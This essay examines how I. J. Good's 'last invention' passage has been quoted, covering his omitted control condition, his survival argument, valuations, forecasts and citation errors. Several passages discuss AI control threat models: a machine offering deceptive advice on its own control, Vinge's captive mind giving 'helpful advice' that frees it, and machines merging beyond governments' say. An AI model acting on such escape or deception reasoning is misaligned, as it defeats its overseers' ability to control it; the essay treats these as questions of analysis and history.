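The University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012) announced plans for a research centre on threats to human survival. It puts only the words "last invention" in quotation marks and completes the sentence with "that mankind will ever make", omitting the condition and, like the Kirkus reviewer, changing "need" to "will". The blog Afflictor then reposted the opening under the headline "This Machine Would Be The 'Last Invention' That Mankind Will Ever Make", which made the changed wording more prominent.

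Two paragraphs later, the University of Cambridge article reports a growing worry that technology may be "the very thing that will end us". A reader could easily conclude that the last invention is the one that kills everybody, and Barrat's title and subtitle suggest the same reading. Good's phrase describes what would happen if people kept the machine under control. Using it as a threat applies it to the case his condition excludes, what might happen if they didn't.

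In *The last invention*, a Rough Type blog post about the proposed Cambridge centre, the technology writer Nicholas Carr notes that the mood has changed. People who imagine the last invention now, he writes, "sense not our deliverance but our demise". He attributes this to people losing faith in computers as they became familiar, and suggests that people have changed more than the future has. He may be right, but the shortened phrase made the change easier because it can be read as either a promise or a threat.

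A quotation can keep the word "need" and still change Good's meaning. *Is General Artificial Intelligence Really the “Last Invention”?*, a version of Frey's article that circulates with his name misspelled as Fry (2026), changes the quotation to "the last invention humanity ever needs". This implies that people would have no use for any further invention, whereas Good's sentence allows that they might always need new medicines, as long as machines can invent them.

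### Two readings of the condition

Good requires the machine to be docile and to explain how to keep it under control, but he doesn't say whether its docility or its explanation would keep it controlled.

On one reading, engineers first make the machine obedient, and it then advises them on keeping it that way. Good's verb "keep" supports this reading, since people can only keep a machine under control if they already control it. His earlier writings also support it. In 1959, he said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Three years later, he wrote of machines that were "properly 'motivated'", and compared training one to bringing up a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. The word "docile" also fits this reading, since it comes from the Latin for "teach" and originally meant "teachable".

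Turing also expected people to control the machines. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", a method that requires no advice from the machine.

Barrat takes the other reading, in which the machine itself supplies the method. He writes that Good doesn't believe people will even know how to control the machine, and that "the machine will have to tell us itself". Good had already proposed this kind of delegation for a different problem in the 1962 chapter, where he says that people needn't work out how the machines would communicate with one another, because the machines would suggest the method.

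The first half of sentence 3 gives another reason to prefer Barrat's reading. A way of controlling an ultraintelligent machine would be an invention, and probably a very difficult one. If the machine didn't provide it, people would have to invent it, so the machine would not be the last invention they needed to make. This would explain why Good mentioned control in a sentence about invention.

The readings overlap, because the machine must be somewhat docile before it can give useful advice, but they differ in how much the builders must achieve beforehand. If control comes first, the builders have to solve most of the problem themselves, whereas if the machine supplies the method, they only need it to answer one question honestly.

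Carr says Good "threw in" the condition "as a quick aside". This fairly describes its form, since Good puts it at the end of the sentence and moves straight on to science fiction. But removing the condition changes Good's claim, which removing an aside would not do. Carr also says that Good didn't think a disobedient machine likely. The forecast sentence offers some support for this, because Good applies "more probable than not" to the last invention as well as to the machine. If that outcome depends on docility, he must have thought docility more likely than not.

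The word "docile" has also drawn an objection. The blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* prints the whole passage and compares the clause to the way men once spoke of educated women, and to the denial of education to Black Americans. The comparison holds only if a machine can have interests that control would harm. Good allowed for that possibility in 1962, when he wrote that "perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all".

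On either reading, Good's condition covers only the first ultraintelligent machine, the "it" that people are to keep under control. After an intelligence explosion, that machine's successors would do most of the inventing. A method that controls the first machine might fail on the tenth, which would be far more intelligent. Good may have assumed that each machine would explain how to control the next, but he doesn't say so.

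### Whether people could believe the advice

If the machine supplies the method of control, people face a difficulty that Good doesn't mention. They need the advice because they aren't sure they can control the machine. But they can rely on that advice only if they already trust the machine, because one that wanted to escape control would also offer a method and call it safe.

Good called his machines "futuristic oracles" in 1962. Bostrom later used "oracle" to mean "an AI that does nothing but answer questions", according to *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to his book. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that such a machine may do terrible things to make answering easier, even though it sounds safe because it doesn't seem to act on the world. He imagines an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those are quick and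 easy to answer.

Some advice is much easier to check than to find, and this is the best reply to the problem of trust. Good's 1962 chapter contains an example, although he uses it for another purpose. He reports that a computer had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. In a triangle AOB whose equal sides meet at O, the program compared AOB with BOA, the same triangle with its corners listed in the opposite order. Since OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, the triangles match and so do their base angles. Few people would think of comparing a triangle with itself, but anyone who knows some school geometry can check the proof in a minute without having to trust the machine.

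A machine might offer a method of control in the same form, as a design with a proof that any machine built that way would stay within certain limits. How much people could trust the method would depend on how well they could check it. For illustration, suppose they think the machine's advice is as likely to be sound as not. Asking the machine whether its advice is sound leaves the probability at 50%, because an honest machine and a deceptive one would both say yes. If people have a test that all sound advice passes and nine out of ten pieces of unsound advice fail, a pass raises the probability to about 91%. If only one in ten pieces of unsound advice fails, a pass raises it to about 53%.

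The reply works well for proofs, which people or simpler machines can check line by line. It is weaker when the advice is about the world. A proof can show that a design satisfies a written specification, but people must still judge whether the specification captures everything they mean by "under control". They also cannot safely test every method, because if one fails they may have lost control of the machine. The machine can also leave something out, and checking what it said may not reveal the omission.

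Good's definition makes the problem worse, because the activities it covers include devising advice that looks sound but isn't. People could therefore safely use the machine's help only where they can check it without being as clever as the machine. Perhaps enough of the control problem can be checked that way, but Good gives no argument that it can.

### What a reader loses without the condition

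The cut is harmful because it makes Good's claim unconditional and removes the problem of control from the passage. In the full sentence, Good tells readers that somebody must find out how to control the machine, though he doesn't pursue the matter there. In the next paragraph he discusses a machine that disobeys by refusing to design its replacement, but he treats it as an obstacle to progress rather than a danger.

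In the Taipei Times, Frey quotes the claim without the condition, then objects that it would hold only if people became unnecessary even as supervisors. But in Good's full sentence people do supervise, since they keep the machine under control. The economist Patrick Francois argues that even if machines were better at every task, people would still have the "almost political task of managing the machines". His argument is compatible with what Good wrote, though it sounds like a rebuttal of the shortened quotation.

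When a writer cuts the condition but discusses control on the next page, readers still learn that the machine could be dangerous. But like Chalmers's readers, they will credit the warning to the later writer, and they will probably take control to be a separate subject, when Good made his claim about the last invention depend on it. Good himself left the condition out when he repeated the claim in his Conclusions, but anyone who had read his paper from the beginning had already seen the condition on page 33.

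A list of quotations on a Roanoke College computer-science page shows how this can happen. It ends Good's sentence at "make" with an ellipsis, which leaves out the condition. Two entries later, it quotes Barrat's interpretation of that condition, including his remarks that control "isn't a given" and that "the machine will have to tell us itself".

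## Survival, value and danger

Good's paper opens with a stronger claim for the ultraintelligent machine than any in the "last invention" passage: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This makes the machine a necessity, not just a way to spare people the work of inventing. Vinge, Kurzweil, Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all left this sentence out of their quotations. Readers who first meet Good in a book about dangerous machines could easily think he was an early critic of them, although he began his paper by urging people to build one soon.

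If human survival depends on the machine, people will die out without it, but building it may not save them. Good doesn't promise that it will, and in Section 2 he says only that the machine will give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely".

Good never explains in the paper what would otherwise kill everyone. He comes closest when he remarks that the machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men". Barrat lists the nuclear arms race, pollution, war "and so on", and says Good felt that only better thinking could save people from them. Some of Barrat's account is guesswork. He also mentions the assassination of President Kennedy as part of the background, but Good had finished his first draft in April 1963, seven months before it. The Cuban missile crisis fits much better, since it happened in October 1962, the month Good gave the first of the talks on which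 he based the paper.

The word "early" matters as much as "survival". Someone who thought people would eventually need the machine could still favor waiting until they knew how to control it. Whether waiting is wise depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Suppose a machine built now has a 50% chance of turning out well, and ten more years of work on control would raise this to 60%. If other dangers have a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, people have about a 90% chance of lasting the ten years, so waiting gives them a 54% chance overall, slightly better than building at once. If that annual risk is 3%, waiting gives only 44%, and building now is better. Good offers no such figures. Either he thought the other dangers were pressing, or he hadn't considered waiting.

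### A megakeynes

In the third paragraph after the passage, Good asks what the machine would be worth. He starts from the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and turns this amount into a unit of currency.

| Amount | In pounds | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 keynes | 10¹¹ | Carter's minimum for Keynes's value to the world |
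| 1 megakeynes | 10¹⁷ | Good's suggested value for the machine |
| 1 millikeynes | 10⁸ | The most that Good expected anyone to raise |

A megakeynes comes to about £30 million for each of the three billion or so people then alive. Good doesn't calculate the factor of a million. He says that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more than Keynes, and that a megakeynes "might not be extravagant" because the machine offers a good chance of survival. So the valuation, like the opening sentence, depends on the belief that the machine would help humanity survive.

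"By definition" goes a little too far. The machine would by definition surpass Keynes at economics, but Keynes was valuable only because governments acted on his ideas. Good had joked about this problem three years earlier, in the 1962 chapter, writing that the machines' suggestions would be effective if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

Spending £10⁸ for a chance at £10¹⁷ breaks even when the chance of success is one in 10⁹. Good gave his own figure, which appears garbled as "108" in Bradbury's web transcription. It may originally have been 10⁻⁸, ten times the break-even chance, but confirming this would require checking the printed page.

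At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, a millikeynes was $280 million. That was less than a third of 1% of the hundred billion dollars that Good estimated the most obvious method, neuron-by-neuron simulation, would cost. He added that even a millikeynes might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

The unit is plainly meant to amuse, but Good was serious about the reasoning, which he used to argue that a very small chance of success would justify a large expense. The weakness of this reasoning is that it would equally justify spending a millikeynes on any other scheme with one chance in a thousand million of securing human survival, and there must be a great many of those.

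### The uncertain sign

Good valued the machine at far more than Keynes, but added in the same sentence, "although the sign is uncertain". He meant that it will make an enormous difference, but he doesn't know whether for better or worse.

He then treats the sign as positive and works out what chance of success would justify the expense. Including the doubt about the sign changes the calculation. Suppose that a machine that turns out badly would do a megakeynes of harm. If p is the probability that the machine, once built, turns out well, its expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, megakeynes.

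| Chance that the machine turns out well | Expected value, in megakeynes | Chance of building it that justifies spending a millikeynes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 million |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1 in 500 million |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1 in 200 million |
| 51% | 0.02 | 1 in 20 million |
| 50% | 0 | None |

The cost hardly matters here. If the chance of a good outcome is 51%, even a one-in-20-million chance of building the machine is enough to justify the money. Below 50%, no chance of building it is enough, and people should refuse the machine even if it were free. If a bad outcome would be twice as bad as a good one is good, the threshold rises to two-thirds. So the important question was whether the machine would turn out well, which Good raised in five words and didn't answer.

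Good's opening sentence is a partial reply. The table compares the machine with a world in which people carry on safely without it, but Good didn't think they would. If people had a 10% chance of long-term survival without the machine and a 40% chance with it, they should build it, even though they probably still wouldn't survive. Someone could therefore be unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative and still want it built early. Writers who leave out the opening sentence omit Good's reason for taking the risk.

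After the valuation, Good turns to "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He contrasts this with surviving indefinitely, so he may have meant extinction. But in Britain a redundant worker is one whose job has disappeared, so he may instead have meant that people would live on with nothing useful to do. On that reading, redundancy is the gloomy version of the "last invention" claim, because people who never have to invent anything again may soon not be needed for anything else.

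Good also asks in the paragraph whether the machine could feel pain, especially if it had chemical artificial neurons, and whether people should dismantle it once it became obsolete. He adds that the machines will create social problems, though they might also be able to solve them, and calls all this "very real and urgent". He doesn't return to any of these dangers in the Conclusions, where he says only that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way".

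The 1962 chapter is more specific about the social problems. Good expected overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because the low-grade robots they designed would be so efficient. He also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict.

His treatment of that last danger is odd, because he offers a happy ending that many later writers would call losing control. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he says, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He calls this a possible route to world government and ends with "Oracles of the world unite!" In this story the machines make the decision, and neither the two governments nor the United Nations has any part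 in it.

### What Vinge said Good left out

Vinge quoted none of this paragraph. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he complained that Good "does not pursue" the runaway's "most disturbing consequences", and he kept the complaint when he revised the essay.

His own list of consequences begins with the physical extinction of the human race, which he thinks may not be the scariest of them. He suggests thinking about the different ways people treat animals. In a world run by superhuman minds, he says, there would still be jobs for minds of about human ability, perhaps as parts of larger systems. Some might be very like people, but so dedicated to one task that today they would be in a mental hospital. He also repeats Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens, which is very close to Good's idea of the human race becoming redundant.

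So Good had named at least one of the consequences that disturbed Vinge, but he did not "pursue" it, to use Vinge's verb. He gives redundancy half a sentence, moves on to pain and dismantling, and in the next paragraph discusses how to raise the money.

The difference shows in how Good and Vinge use the same number. Good estimated that computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain, and he used the figure to consider how many of the machine's parts would have to work at once. Vinge uses the same ratio for an argument Good could have made in 1965. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, he argues, the captive could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. At that ratio, an hour for the masters is 114 years for the prisoner.

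A 58-page paper mostly about the brain had little room for such things. Good had a better opportunity in the 1962 chapter, which was entirely about the social implications of AI, but he dealt with the conflict between machines in a joke. Vinge's judgement is fair even if we take that chapter into account.

Vinge objects that the machine Good describes would not be humankind's "tool". Good never called it one. He thought that people would fear it, respect it and possibly love it, and he worried about whether they had the right to take it apart. Readers of the extract couldn't know this. Good's condition that the machine be docile does treat it as something people would control, so Vinge was attacking a view that Good partly held, but Good's view was less simple than the extract suggests.

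Vinge does mention Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which concerns how superior minds should treat lesser ones. He raises it in the same discussion of how bad the future might be, and again at the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, as a glimpse of the ethics such an era might need.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good later took back his opening sentence. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Barrat prints part of what he submitted, which he wrote in the third person. Good recalls the sentence, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and adds that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He writes that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and that "we are lemmings".

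The evidence for this is good, but it reaches the public only through Barrat. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years. Before she found the document, she had told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, so her memory and the text support each other. Barrat's quotation from the biography has an ellipsis near the beginning.

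Good was evidently surer that people would lose control of the machines than that they would die. He "suspects" that the outcome will be extinction, but he "thinks" that people cannot stop the machines from taking over. Barrat blurs this distinction when he says that he and Good both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well.

Taken literally, the substitution also reads strangely. "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" means that people will not die out unless somebody builds one. Good probably just wanted to reverse his old sentence by changing a single word. Still, even the literal version reverses his advice, because it implies that not building the machine, which he had treated as fatal in 1965, would have kept people safe if only they had been able to hold back.

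Good's own mention of the Cold War suggests one reason he may have changed his mind. He had accepted an uncertain machine because the alternative looked worse. By 1998 the Soviet Union was gone, and if he then thought people had a fair chance without the machine, the same reasoning would have counted against building it, even if he was no more pessimistic about machines than before. But his view of the machines' builders seems to have changed too. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines settling their countries' rivalry by joining together, whereas the biography gives international competition as the reason nobody could stop.

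Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) contains almost the same argument. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". The economic and military advantages were so great, he argued, that a country which banned the machines would only ensure that another got them first. Five years later, Good had reached the consequence that Vinge had accused him of not pursuing. It is unknown whether Good had read Vinge.

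Good had written about the danger before he made this change. In 1959 he named the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome, and in 1970 he considered whether people could simply unplug a dangerous machine. Few readers could have learned of his final view, though. When Virginia Tech reissued part of the 1965 paper in 2005, the catalogue abstract still opened with the sentence about survival, seven years after Good had proposed replacing its most important word.

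### Advocate or warner?

The excerpts arguably hid Good's optimism. In 1965 he believed that people needed the machine to survive, put its value at £10¹⁷ and hoped that progress by about 1980 would attract large grants. The three sentences usually quoted include none of this. A reader who sees only the claim that human intelligence would be "left far behind", in a book called *Our Final Invention*, has no reason to suspect that Good was in favour of building the machine.

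Good already had the worry that he expressed in 1998, but most of the excerpts leave it out. The only worry in the three sentences is the condition about keeping the machine under control, which many writers removed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which exists because its members fear such machines, removed it too. The quotation in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends with a full stop after "make", so it contains no warning from Good.

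The collection on organism.earth begins with the paper's opening sentence, about survival, and then gives the "last invention" passage without its condition, so Good appears to be an advocate with no reservations. This selection is less faithful to the paper than the usual excerpt with the condition included, even though it quotes more of his words.

The first view better describes Good's position in 1965. He advocated building the machine but knew that he might be wrong, and the usual excerpt leaves out both his strongest reason for building it and his frankest doubts about it. He came to look like someone giving a warning only when the shortened passage appeared alongside more alarming material, such as Vinge's description of a runaway beyond control on the same page of Kurzweil's book, or "the End of the Human Era" in Barrat's subtitle.

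In the 1998 biography, Good wrote that he "now" suspected extinction, and he proposed to replace a word. He would not have needed to replace it if he had meant extinction the first time, so the biography does not show that the paper had been a warning all along. Writers can fairly cite Good's 1998 view as testimony to the danger if they give the date. Barrat does, and he also prints the opening sentence, so his readers can see how much Good's view had changed.

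## The forecast and the technical programme behind it

Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early, and he expected them to succeed. On page 78 he writes that it is "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century ...". He adds that it will be the last invention people need make, because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. This forecast opens his Conclusions, right after he warns that they are mainly his own opinions.

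Good then predicts that the machine will need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. It will probably contain a very large artificial neural network, in which simple units connected like nerve cells learn by strengthening or weakening their connections. He expects it to control an ordinary computer costing millions of dollars, to be good at language and to work with the meanings of statements. Near the end of the Conclusions he adds that people will educate it partly by positive and negative reinforcement. He thinks teaching it will be easier if it is something of a robot.

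In Section 2, some forty pages earlier, Good says it is not "entirely certain" that the machine must be ultraparallel. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may perform far more operations than a computer made of reliable parts would need. He leaves this doubt out of the Conclusions.

### A machine that people could afford

In the passage, Good argues about what follows if an ultraintelligent machine exists. In the technical body, Sections 3 to 8, he considers how people might build the first one affordably. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron would cost far more than he expected anyone to raise, so he looked for savings, and he thought the way a machine stores meaning was a promising place to find them. He published one of the talks behind the paper as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence".

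A small calculation in Section 8 shows the connection between meaning and cost most clearly. Good supposes that people could express each proposition (what a statement asserts, whatever its wording) in a hundred ways. Somebody's memory might link two propositions, such as that the ferry is late and that we shall miss our train.

- A memory that stored wordings would need 100 entries for each proposition. A memory that stored meanings would need one, which saves a factor of 100.
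- To connect the two propositions, the memory of wordings would need a link from every wording of one to every wording of the other. That is 100 × 100, or 10,000 links, where the memory of meanings would need one.

The saving on links matters more for recall, because people usually need several related facts in mind to recall another. Good calls the number 100 "a pure guess", but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. With only ten wordings for each proposition, the savings would still be factors of 10 and 100.

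The comparison overstates the advantage of storing meanings, since nobody would design a memory to hold every possible wording. A machine could save just as much by translating each statement into one standard wording and storing only that. Good considers this in Section 4 but thinks a language of standard wordings would be extremely difficult to design. It might be logically impossible, he writes, "or perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" He prefers a neural network because it might learn meanings through reinforcement, much as a child does, and its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first.

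Good used Hebb's theory to explain how a network could hold a meaning. An assembly is a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second and embody a single thought. When it dies down, smaller groups within it stay active for some seconds and help determine the next thought. Good proposed that these smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, are the physical form of a statement's meaning.

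### From a theory to a date

Good also guessed how much hardware a careful design could save. He wrote that a well-designed machine of perhaps 10⁹ components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one of 10¹³ might do equally well. (The web transcription has lost both superscripts.) The better design would then need only one ten-thousandth as many components. If the number of components that a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months, waiting for cheaper hardware would take about twenty years to gain the same factor. Good didn't make this calculation, but it helps explain why he spent 44 pages on technical matters, given his belief that survival depended on the *early* construction of the machine.

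However, Good does not derive his date of 2000 from the theory in the technical body of the paper. He warns that without advances in theory, the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive. He also thinks that most of the struggle will be to build a machine as intelligent as an ape, because he finds a baby's first ability to get to know objects and sounds more remarkable than anything it learns later.

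Good comes closest to a timetable in Section 2, where he hopes for large grants by about 1980, which would leave twenty years to build the machine. He is also sure that large computers will by then run at a billion pulses a second, a rate that commercial processors reached only in 2000.

### What an excerpt can leave out

The explosion argument doesn't depend on Good's theory of the brain. It starts from a machine that far surpasses everybody and requires further premises about later designs, but none about how the first machine stores a memory. A reader who thinks Hebb was wrong about neurons can still accept the argument, and agreeing with everything Good writes about subassemblies doesn't commit a reader to expecting an explosion. Good also separates the two subjects when he hopes that his theory will contribute to psychology even if the first machine has no vast neural network. An excerpt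 can therefore state the argument fairly without mentioning the brain.

The excerpt describes what the first machine would do but omits Good's reason for expecting that anyone could build it, so readers may conclude that he took this for granted. Other writers can combine the argument with a different forecast. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, write that people "may" create human-level AI this century, and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards.

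The collection on organism.earth does include some of the technical body. It reproduces two extracts from Section 8 about the economy of meaning, followed by the forecast sentence, including the reason given for it. But the site cuts the opening words of both extracts, "We have argued that" and "It is clear therefore that", without marking the omission, so two conclusions look like bare assertions. It also omits the calculation about wordings that comes between the extracts in the paper, so readers learn that storing meanings is economical but not how much it saves.

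Vinge quotes Good's forecast but not Good's reason for it, and he gives a different reason for his own forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he writes that computer hardware has followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he bases his expectation of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on that trend. Good expected computers to become much faster than the brain, but he thought speed alone would probably not be enough, because the brain has so many parts working at once.

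Unlike Good's theory, a hardware trend can be measured, but it gives no date unless people also know how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reports that participants in a 1992 workshop at the company Thinking Machines disagreed enormously about this. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others thought single neurons might be far more capable than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the smaller gap would close in about 15 years and the larger in about 50. Most participants expected computers to match the brain's power in ten to forty years.

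Vinge also concedes that devising the software will probably be "a tricky process", so he expects self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware has substantially overtaken the brain. The technical part of Good's paper is about what to do with the hardware once people have it, which Vinge's trend doesn't explain.

### Dropped, or quoted alone

Most writers who quote the passage, including Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, leave out the forecast, so readers don't learn from the quotation that Good expected the machine by 2000. The omission doesn't harm the argument, but it flatters Good when a writer presents him as a prophet, because readers see the idea that lasted without the date he missed.

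Critics make the opposite selection. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online register of failed predictions, quotes only the forecast sentence, ends it at "will be built" with a full stop, and gives the predicted arrival as 2000. The entry's explanation is that the century ended without a machine that matched general human intelligence. This is true and more than enough to show that the forecast failed, since Good's definition requires far more than a match.

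The entry is less accurate about what Good was claiming. It describes the quotation as the foundational statement of the intelligence explosion, but the compiler cut the later part of the sentence, where Good mentions the explosion. The entry also gives 2000 as the predicted arrival, whereas Good judged only that arrival by then was "more probable than not", a phrase the quotation keeps.

The same register is less fair to Vinge. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge* says his forecast expired in 2023, thirty years after the essay. But the range Vinge gave in the essay runs to 2030, so the forecast has not yet expired.

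Boys Who Cried AI also lists a claim by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in several kinds of job, so Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. Good's forecast, by contrast, means the same thing in context on page 78 as it does when quoted alone.

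### Good's other dates

The 1965 forecast was one of at least four. Muehlhauser collected the others from Good's writings of 1959, 1962 and 1970.

| Written | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989), provided it came within a century |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
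| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's best guess for the machine's arrival moved sixteen years later, from 1978 to 1994. *How We're Predicting AI*, an analysis of many such forecasts, found evidence that people tend to predict that AI will arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Good's best guesses of 1959, 1962 and 1970 were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. The 1965 sentence, which allows up to 35 years, is more cautious than the guesses of 1959 and 1962. All four dates passed in Good's lifetime.

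In the 1962 chapter, Good had also allowed that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. In that case, machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

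Some of Good's contemporaries were more doubtful. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected no "spectacular results" within a decade or two from attempts to imitate the brain at the level of its neurons, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He pointed out that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at most, and that even with the brain's ten billion (his figure), nobody would know how to connect them. Good's theory of subassemblies was a first attempt at that problem. Shannon's forecast extended only to about 1983, so it counts heavily against Good's date of 1978 but has little bearing on the end of the century.

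Other computer scientists were divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and America, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, another 32% within fifty, and 42% later. Good was relatively optimistic, particularly as an ultraintelligent machine is much harder to build than one with adult human intelligence, but a sizeable minority had similar expectations.

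### What the missed date refutes

No ultraintelligent machine appeared in the twentieth century. How much this counts against Good as a forecaster depends on how sure he was. If Good meant a probability of 60% and a sceptic at the time would have said 10%, the probability of reaching 2000 without the machine was 40% for Good and 90% for the sceptic, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a little over two to one. If Good had been 99% sure, it would favour the sceptic by ninety to one. In the technical body of the paper, Good calls the logarithm of such a ratio a "weight of evidence".

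The failed forecast is also some evidence against the technical programme, which Good hoped would make the machine affordable, but it doesn't show whether the theory, the money or the hardware fell short. His description of the machine has proved more accurate than his date. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, handle language easily and learn partly by reinforcement. But their designers did not use his subassemblies, and none of these systems far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.

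The explosion argument is different because it is conditional. Good argued that an explosion would follow if people built an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody built one in the twentieth century, so events neither refuted nor supported the argument. To refute it, a critic has to show that even such a machine might not start an explosion, as Thorstad tries to do with his evidence that good ideas become harder to find.

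## Wrong dates, wrong publications and wrong authors

Good's paper appears with three different years, 1964, 1965 and 1966, and Virginia Tech's reprint of a few of its pages adds a fourth, 2005. Each year refers to something real, but writers make errors when they use one for the wrong purpose. Good gave the early dates himself in a note on the first page.

| Date | What happened | Source of the date |
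|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Good speaks at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles | Good's note |
| January 1963 | He speaks at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body | Good's note |
| April 1963 | He finishes the first draft | Good's note |
| May 1964 | He finishes a "slightly amended version" | Good's note |
| 1965 | Academic Press publishes volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* | Copyright year and library records |
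| 1966 | No known event | The publisher's online metadata |
| March 2005 | Virginia Tech reissues three pages | The university's catalogue |

Citations of Good's paper should give 1965 as the year, and 2005 only when citing the reprint. BibBase, an online bibliography service, lists the paper under 1965, and Virginia Tech's record of the reprint marks the original volume "©1965".

The year 1966 seems to come from ScienceDirect, the publisher's database. The Longterm Wiki's record of Good's paper, which draws on that database, has 1965 in the title and 1966 in the year field. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography also lists the paper under 1966, and the website Gwern.net files its scan of the printed pages under the same year. The volume may not have reached readers until early 1966, or the database may be wrong. Either way, a writer who follows the publisher's metadata has a defensible date,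 but readers who see both "Good 1965" and "Good 1966" may think he wrote two papers.

The blog flyingpenguin has "Good 1964" in its headline and quotes the note that explains the year. Good finished the text in 1964, so a historian might reasonably use that date. But as a citation it directs readers to the wrong book, because the 1964 volume of *Advances in Computers* is volume 5, which includes a chapter that Good cites.

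April 1963 is the best date to use for what Good knew or expected when he wrote, since he made only slight changes afterwards. In Section 2 he mentions "the recent IEEE meetings", which took place about two years before the date on the volume. Boys Who Cried AI gives his forecast 35 years, from 1965 to 2000. He must have written the forecast by May 1964, and probably a year earlier, so he was allowing 36 or 37 years.

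The reference list is later than the text. Three entries for Good's own work contain the year 1965, and he describes two of them as still in press. Somebody must have updated the list after May 1964, unless Good was guessing when the works would appear.

### The argument before 1965

The best-known excerpts leave out the bracket at the end of sentence 2, in which Good cites a book review, a research report and a chapter. Readers can use these to trace the argument back to fourteen years before the paper.

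*Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951) discusses a British physicist's book on computers. In the review, Good considered the threshold between a machine intellectually inferior to a man and one superior to him, which he thought "would probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming". This connects superiority with a machine's ability to change its own instructions, but a machine could cross that threshold and improve no further. Good evidently saw the review as part of the same line of thought, because he cited it in both 1962 and 1965 to support his claim about an explosion.

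By 1959 Good had also described the runaway process, in a report for IBM dated 2 June. The report grew out of a lecture that the company's research laboratory sponsored on 17 December 1958. Good supposes that somebody designs a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and puts it to work designing a better one. He writes that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", with "explosion" in quotation marks, as in 1965. In the next sentence he gives the choice between Utopia and extermination.

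In 1959 Good also made a claim about speed that is missing from the famous passage. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to "the critical size". If so, the world would go from no really capable machine to plenty of superb ones after "only a very short transition period". He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. "Critical size" is also a term from nuclear physics, for the amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, which may be why the word "explosion" occurred to him. The 1959 claim gives some support to writers who say Good expected a sudden explosion, but they should cite that date and keep his "probable".

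The third reference is to Good's 1962 chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited with A. J. Mayne and J. Maynard Smith. In his 1965 paper, Good lists the anthology under its New York publisher with the year 1963, so "Good 1962" and "Good 1963" can mean the same chapter.

In the chapter Good describes a route to the explosion:

1. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
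2. At many times the expense, they build one with that of a human baby.
3. For "a further small percentage increase in cost", they reach "the baby Newton and better".
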